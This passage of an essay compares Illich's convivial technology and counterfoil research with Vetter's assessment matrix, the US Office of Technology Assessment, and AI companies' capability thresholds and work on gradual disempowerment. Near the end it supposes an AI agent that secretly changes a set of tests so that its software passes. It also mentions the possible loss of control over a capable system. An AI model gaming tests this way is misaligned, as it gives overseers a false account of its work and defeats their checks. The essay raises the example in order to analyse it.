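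| Dimension | What a group discusses |
|---|---|
| Relatedness | What the technology brings about between people |
| Access | Who can build or use it, and how |
| Adaptability | How independent it is, and how well it combines with other things |
| Bio-interaction | How it affects living organisms |
| Appropriateness | Whether the input is reasonable for the output in that setting |

A group considers each dimension at four levels (materials, production, use and infrastructure), which gives a grid of 20 fields. In the field for access and production, a group assessing a cargo bike might ask whether people without special training can build the frame from free plans. Groups can use the grid to assess their own work, teachers can use it in political education, and researchers can use it to make technology developers' values explicit.

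In *Konviviale Technik*, Vetter (2023) describes several versions of the matrix. One leaves the fields empty, one fills them with pairs of opposites, and one adds a scale from −3 to +3. Some people found the scale easier, but she stopped recommending it because it distracted from the discussion and gave a false impression of measurement. Some groups confused what their project was with what they hoped it would become, especially on access. A workshop at a 2015 degrowth summer school therefore suggested filling in the matrix twice, once for the present and once for the vision, to show where the two differed most.

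Vetter thinks that about half of the terms in the matrix could in principle be measured. She recommends using the matrix after a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste. The group uses the data but has to negotiate the decision. This is close to Illich's division between measurement and lay judgment, and more practical than anything he proposed.

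Vetter can be criticised for taking her standards from the same kind of projects that she then assesses, but she replies that this was the point. By the usual criteria the projects would probably do badly, since they add little economic value, save little carbon dioxide in production and may often neglect workplace safety. Yet they matter a great deal to the people involved, and the matrix shows why. Her reply is a good defence of the matrix as a way of making values explicit, but a weaker one of it as a test, because a group that judges itself by its own values is unlikely to discover that it is doing harm. The matrix also has no thresholds, so it can show that a technology is less accessible than its makers would like, but not that it has grown too large.

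Recent authors have mostly used the idea of convivial technology as a guide to design and policy. In UUniCORN's *Technological Innovation from a Post-Growth Perspective* (2026), researchers at Uppsala University adopt Vetter's criteria but think she says too little about how it feels to live with a technology. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the matrix and argues that AI can be convivial as a specialised tool but not as an agent that makes decisions for people.

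In *Convivial Fabrication* (2026), Batra, Zunder and colleagues drew directly on Illich and interviewed 23 woodworkers, metalworkers and fibre artists about the software they used. Illustration software, for example, guides a laser cutter along a fixed line without adjusting for a burl in the wood. The study ends with seven design principles, such as working with imperfect materials and keeping tools modular. This is a modest form of the second task of counterfoil research, although design principles are not yet tools.

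Philipp Nicolas Lutz wants convivial technology to guide the European Union's regional development funding. In their introduction to the journal issue that includes his contribution, Kastenhofer and colleagues ask what democratic authority professional assessors would have to judge public policy by such standards. Under Illich's principles, the assessors would have no such authority of their own and could only present their findings to the people who have to live with the result.

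## Technology assessment and AI safety research compared with Illich's proposal

While Illich was finishing *Tools for Conviviality*, the US Congress was setting up an office for technology assessment. In technology assessment, experts study a technology's likely consequences to inform the people who have to decide on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009), a House committee began serious work on the subject in 1965, and a subcommittee published a report on the side effects of technical innovations in October 1966.

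Many members of Congress wanted advice from outside the agencies whose plans they were judging. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its money. Illich distrusted professions for much the same reason, but he wanted laypeople to judge them, while Congress hired its own experts.

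### The Office of Technology Assessment

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (US Congress, 1972) gave the new Office of Technology Assessment the task of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Its staff had to identify these impacts and, where possible, their causes. They also had to find other technical means of carrying out a programme, and other programmes that would serve the same goals, and compare the effects of these alternatives. The office could hire contractors but could not run laboratories. Congress intended to use the findings as "one factor" in its decisions.

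Most Office of Technology Assessment studies began with a request from a committee's chairman and its senior member from the other party, according to the office's *The Assessment Process*. The staff checked whether the office had the resources and whether both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. If the board agreed, the office chose an advisory panel, collected and analysed data, and obtained reports from contractors. The board reviewed every major study before its release.

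The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped its funding in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Critics had complained that its reports took too long, duplicated other agencies' work and were sometimes biased. Congress never repealed the Act, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff. Congress later turned to its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

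### How counterfoil research differs

Illich does not argue against technology assessment by name, so part of the contrast is inferred. He comes closest when he says that general systems analysis protects people "for further consumption", and he might have said the same of the new office. But he does not object to assessing technologies as such. In his introduction, he hopes for a theory that would give opposing parties a common language for "the assessment of social programs or technologies".

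An assessment usually dealt with one technology or programme, while counterfoil research deals with people's relationship to their tools as a whole. Suppose Congress is considering a subsidy for faster commuter trains. The office would estimate the trains' cost, noise and energy use and compare them with alternatives such as more buses. A counterfoil researcher would ask whether people in the region already spend too much of their lives travelling, and whether faster trains would push homes and jobs even further apart. The office could have asked this too, since Congress wanted to know about social and political effects as well as physical ones. But each new railway, road and airport might pass its own assessment even if together they took transport past its second watershed.

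Technology assessment and Illich's counterfoil research also have different standards of success. Congress asked for alternative ways of "achieving requisite goals", so the goals came from outside the assessment. Illich complained that people define their needs as abstract goals and then let technocrats apply "escalating solutions" to them. An assessment succeeds if Congress gets sound information in time to use it. By Illich's standard, a well-informed decision to build too many motorways would still be a failure.

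The Office of Technology Assessment relied on professional staff, contractors and an advisory council made up mostly of eminent or experienced people. Illich did not want a new kind of expert, but in 1973 he did not say who would do the research instead. Others shared his concern, and the Congressional Research Service lists too few opportunities for public input among the criticisms of the office. But the office had a client, Congress, that had asked for its reports. Counterfoil researchers would have no such client, so a legislature could not close them down but would also have no obligation to read their findings.

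The last difference, whether the result advises or excludes, is smaller than it looks, because counterfoil researchers would have no more power to ban a tool than the office had. The office could only advise. Illich calls "exclusion of the malignant tool" one of the two main priorities for politics, but he leaves the decision to a majority and says that nobody should apply his criteria mechanically. Counterfoil researchers would, however, seriously consider from the start whether a community should do without a tool.

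### Where the two approaches meet

People who worked on technology assessment soon raised some of the same objections. Giandomenico Majone wrote *Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key* (1977) at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which specialized in the kind of analysis Illich distrusted. Majone does not cite Illich, but he argues that powerful interests and institutions narrow the options that assessors take seriously. In its assessment of teaching aids, for example, the US National Academy of Engineering identified four strategies, three of which differed only in funding.

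Majone also distinguishes a technology's effectiveness, its performance under controlled conditions, from its efficiency, its performance in full-scale use. His example is the car, which can remain effective but become inefficient as many more people use it. This is close to Illich's second watershed. Testing a single car would not reveal the problem.

Majone describes the standard procedure as listing the possible outcomes, estimating how likely they were and working out the gains and losses for each party, so that the decision-maker only had to weigh the results. He thought this required a clear objective and precise data, which assessors never had. He thought they would do better to find out which goals the existing constraints ruled out, an idea that resembles Illich's "negative design criteria". He wanted citizens to take part and experts to argue against each other, much as Illich wanted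 people to use adversarial legal procedure. As evidence that outside criticism works, he says nuclear engineers built few safety features, such as containment shells, where the public had not pressured them. But Majone mainly wanted unorthodox options to get a fair hearing, while Illich wanted to close some options off.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Illich had already noticed this second problem, writing that people usually discover a radical monopoly too late. He hoped that natural scales would give an earlier warning, so that townspeople could be suspicious of very fast vehicles before anyone had measured the harm. Collingridge preferred to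 choose technologies that people could correct or abandon later. Collingridge's approach is safer because it does not depend on predicting the harm correctly, and Illich's forecast of starvation shows how wrong such predictions can be.

Later forms of assessment gave laypeople a larger role. In the consensus conferences that Denmark began holding in 1987, a panel of about 15 citizens questioned experts for several days and then wrote its own conclusions. These panels came much closer to Illich's idea of lay judgment than the American office did, although they still normally consider one technology at a time. Technology assessment has also used Illich's ideas directly. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) mentions a framework by Delles and Mert that uses conviviality to assess water technologies for local communities.

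### Thresholds for AI models

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems that act against people's intentions. There is no evidence that Illich influenced it, and the comparison here is an inference. The most obvious resemblance is that some AI developers also use thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which its developer has said stronger safeguards must apply.

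The AI company Anthropic applied a capability threshold in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, participants who could use it scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic therefore strengthened its protection against theft of the model and added filters to block help with such weapons before releasing it. Under the company's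 policy at the time, the chief executive and another company officer were responsible for the decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) follow a similar pattern, though all three companies revise their rules often. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches the "Critical" level. A group of employees advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

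These thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas Illich's concern how far a society has come to depend on a tool. A modest AI system that fills in forms would not come near a capability threshold, but if every public office stopped accepting forms from people who did not use it, Illich would call it a radical monopoly. A model that could help a novice start an epidemic would be dangerous even if only a hundred people had access to it, and no study of dependence would reveal that danger.

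The two approaches also differ in what happens when a limit is crossed. Anthropic's threshold led to safeguards, after which people could use the model. A developer that cannot provide adequate safeguards may have to hold a model back, but the aim is normally to make release safe. Illich asks whether a community would be better off without the tool, even if it works as intended. He would also object to companies judging their own products, for the same reasons he opposed letting experts set limits. OpenAI's provision about competitors supports his objection, because it weakens the limit by making it depend on what rivals do.

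The draft SAFE AI Act, a bill under discussion in the US Congress, would move some of these decisions to the government. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Illich also called for limits on "the rate of compulsory change", and such a limit on AI might give law and tradition time to adjust. But the draft would give the work to official evaluators, while Illich wanted laypeople to make such decisions.

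### Dependence on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, is closer to Illich's proposal than the company frameworks are. It describes how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden disaster or a single system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose the means to make them do so. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from a strike. The losses reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

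Illich would have recognised much of this, including the point that nobody has to intend the result. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure people's loss of influence before it becomes irreversible, which is close to the first task of counterfoil research. But Illich feared that people would become unable to live without their institutions, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions that no longer need people. The second situation may be worse, because Illich's remedies, such as a majority vote for limits, assume that people still have the power to make a government comply.

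Other authors apply Illich's ideas to AI directly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* starts from the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. It argues that AI is unlikely to serve people well if the economy that produces it pursues endless growth. Its remedies include caps on resource use and "satisficing", which means aiming for enough of something rather than as much as possible. It also proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource people share and govern together, and prioritizing AI tools over agents.

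This preference has a good basis in Illich, who wanted people to have "new tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them". But people can also become dependent on a system that is not an agent. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, examine AI tools that translate sign language. They fear that hearing people and public bodies will treat automatic translation as good enough and no longer feel responsible for learning and maintaining sign language. Deaf people would then have to adapt their signing to what the software recognises, and a tool meant to include them could isolate them further. Seron and Fynes compare this to Illich's claim that cars created more distance than they bridged. Their argument is philosophical and does not show that this has happened, but it does show why calling an AI system a tool gives little assurance that people will not become dependent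 on it. A better test would be whether a deaf person can still get a human interpreter.

Calvo and Peters, who work on dementia care, are more hopeful. They want to design conversational AI that supports relationships between patients, families and carers. Nearly a million people in the United Kingdom live with dementia, and one model of care needs a case officer for every 40 patients, or about 25,000 officers. Calvo and Peters doubt that the country could afford or find so many. They accept that avoiding AI will sometimes be best, but think that using it carefully may be the best way to improve care in other cases. They note that Illich proposed no measures of conviviality, and suggest using psychological questionnaires about autonomy and feelings of connection to others. These questionnaires rely on individuals' reports about themselves, so they could miss harm to a family or community.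 For example, a patient might be pleased with an AI companion while relatives gradually stopped visiting.

### Safer cars and machines without ends

Illich remarked that safer cars make society more dependent on cars, and AI safety research could have the same effect. Anthropic might have had to withhold its model, or governments might have restricted it, if it had lacked filters against weapons advice. The filters could let more people use the model, and employers and schools could start to rely on it. Each time researchers remove a danger, society has one less reason to ask how much AI it wants.

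But Illich saw that protecting consumers could also lead to limits. He wrote that cars might become too expensive to buy and medicines too expensive to test. Strict safety requirements could slow AI in the same way. Leaving a technology dangerous so that people will reject it would also be a poor strategy, since many would keep using it and some would be hurt. The car argument is a much stronger reason to study dependence as well as safety than to do less safety research.

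Illich has less to offer on AI systems that pursue goals. He insists that "only persons have ends and that only persons can work toward them", and that machines merely reduce people to impotent helpers. But safety researchers also worry about systems that behave as if they had aims. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make its software pass a set of tests, and the agent secretly changes the tests. The company has to detect and prevent such behaviour whether or not the agent truly has ends. Illich's account of natural scales would not help it do so, since the fault would be the same in a small workshop as in a large corporation.

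Capability thresholds also have the practical advantage that developers can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it. The tests are far from exact, and Anthropic found that it could not tell whether its model had crossed a threshold. Radical monopoly appears only after a tool has spread, but a society can usually survive long enough to notice it. A society might not recover from an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over a very capable system.
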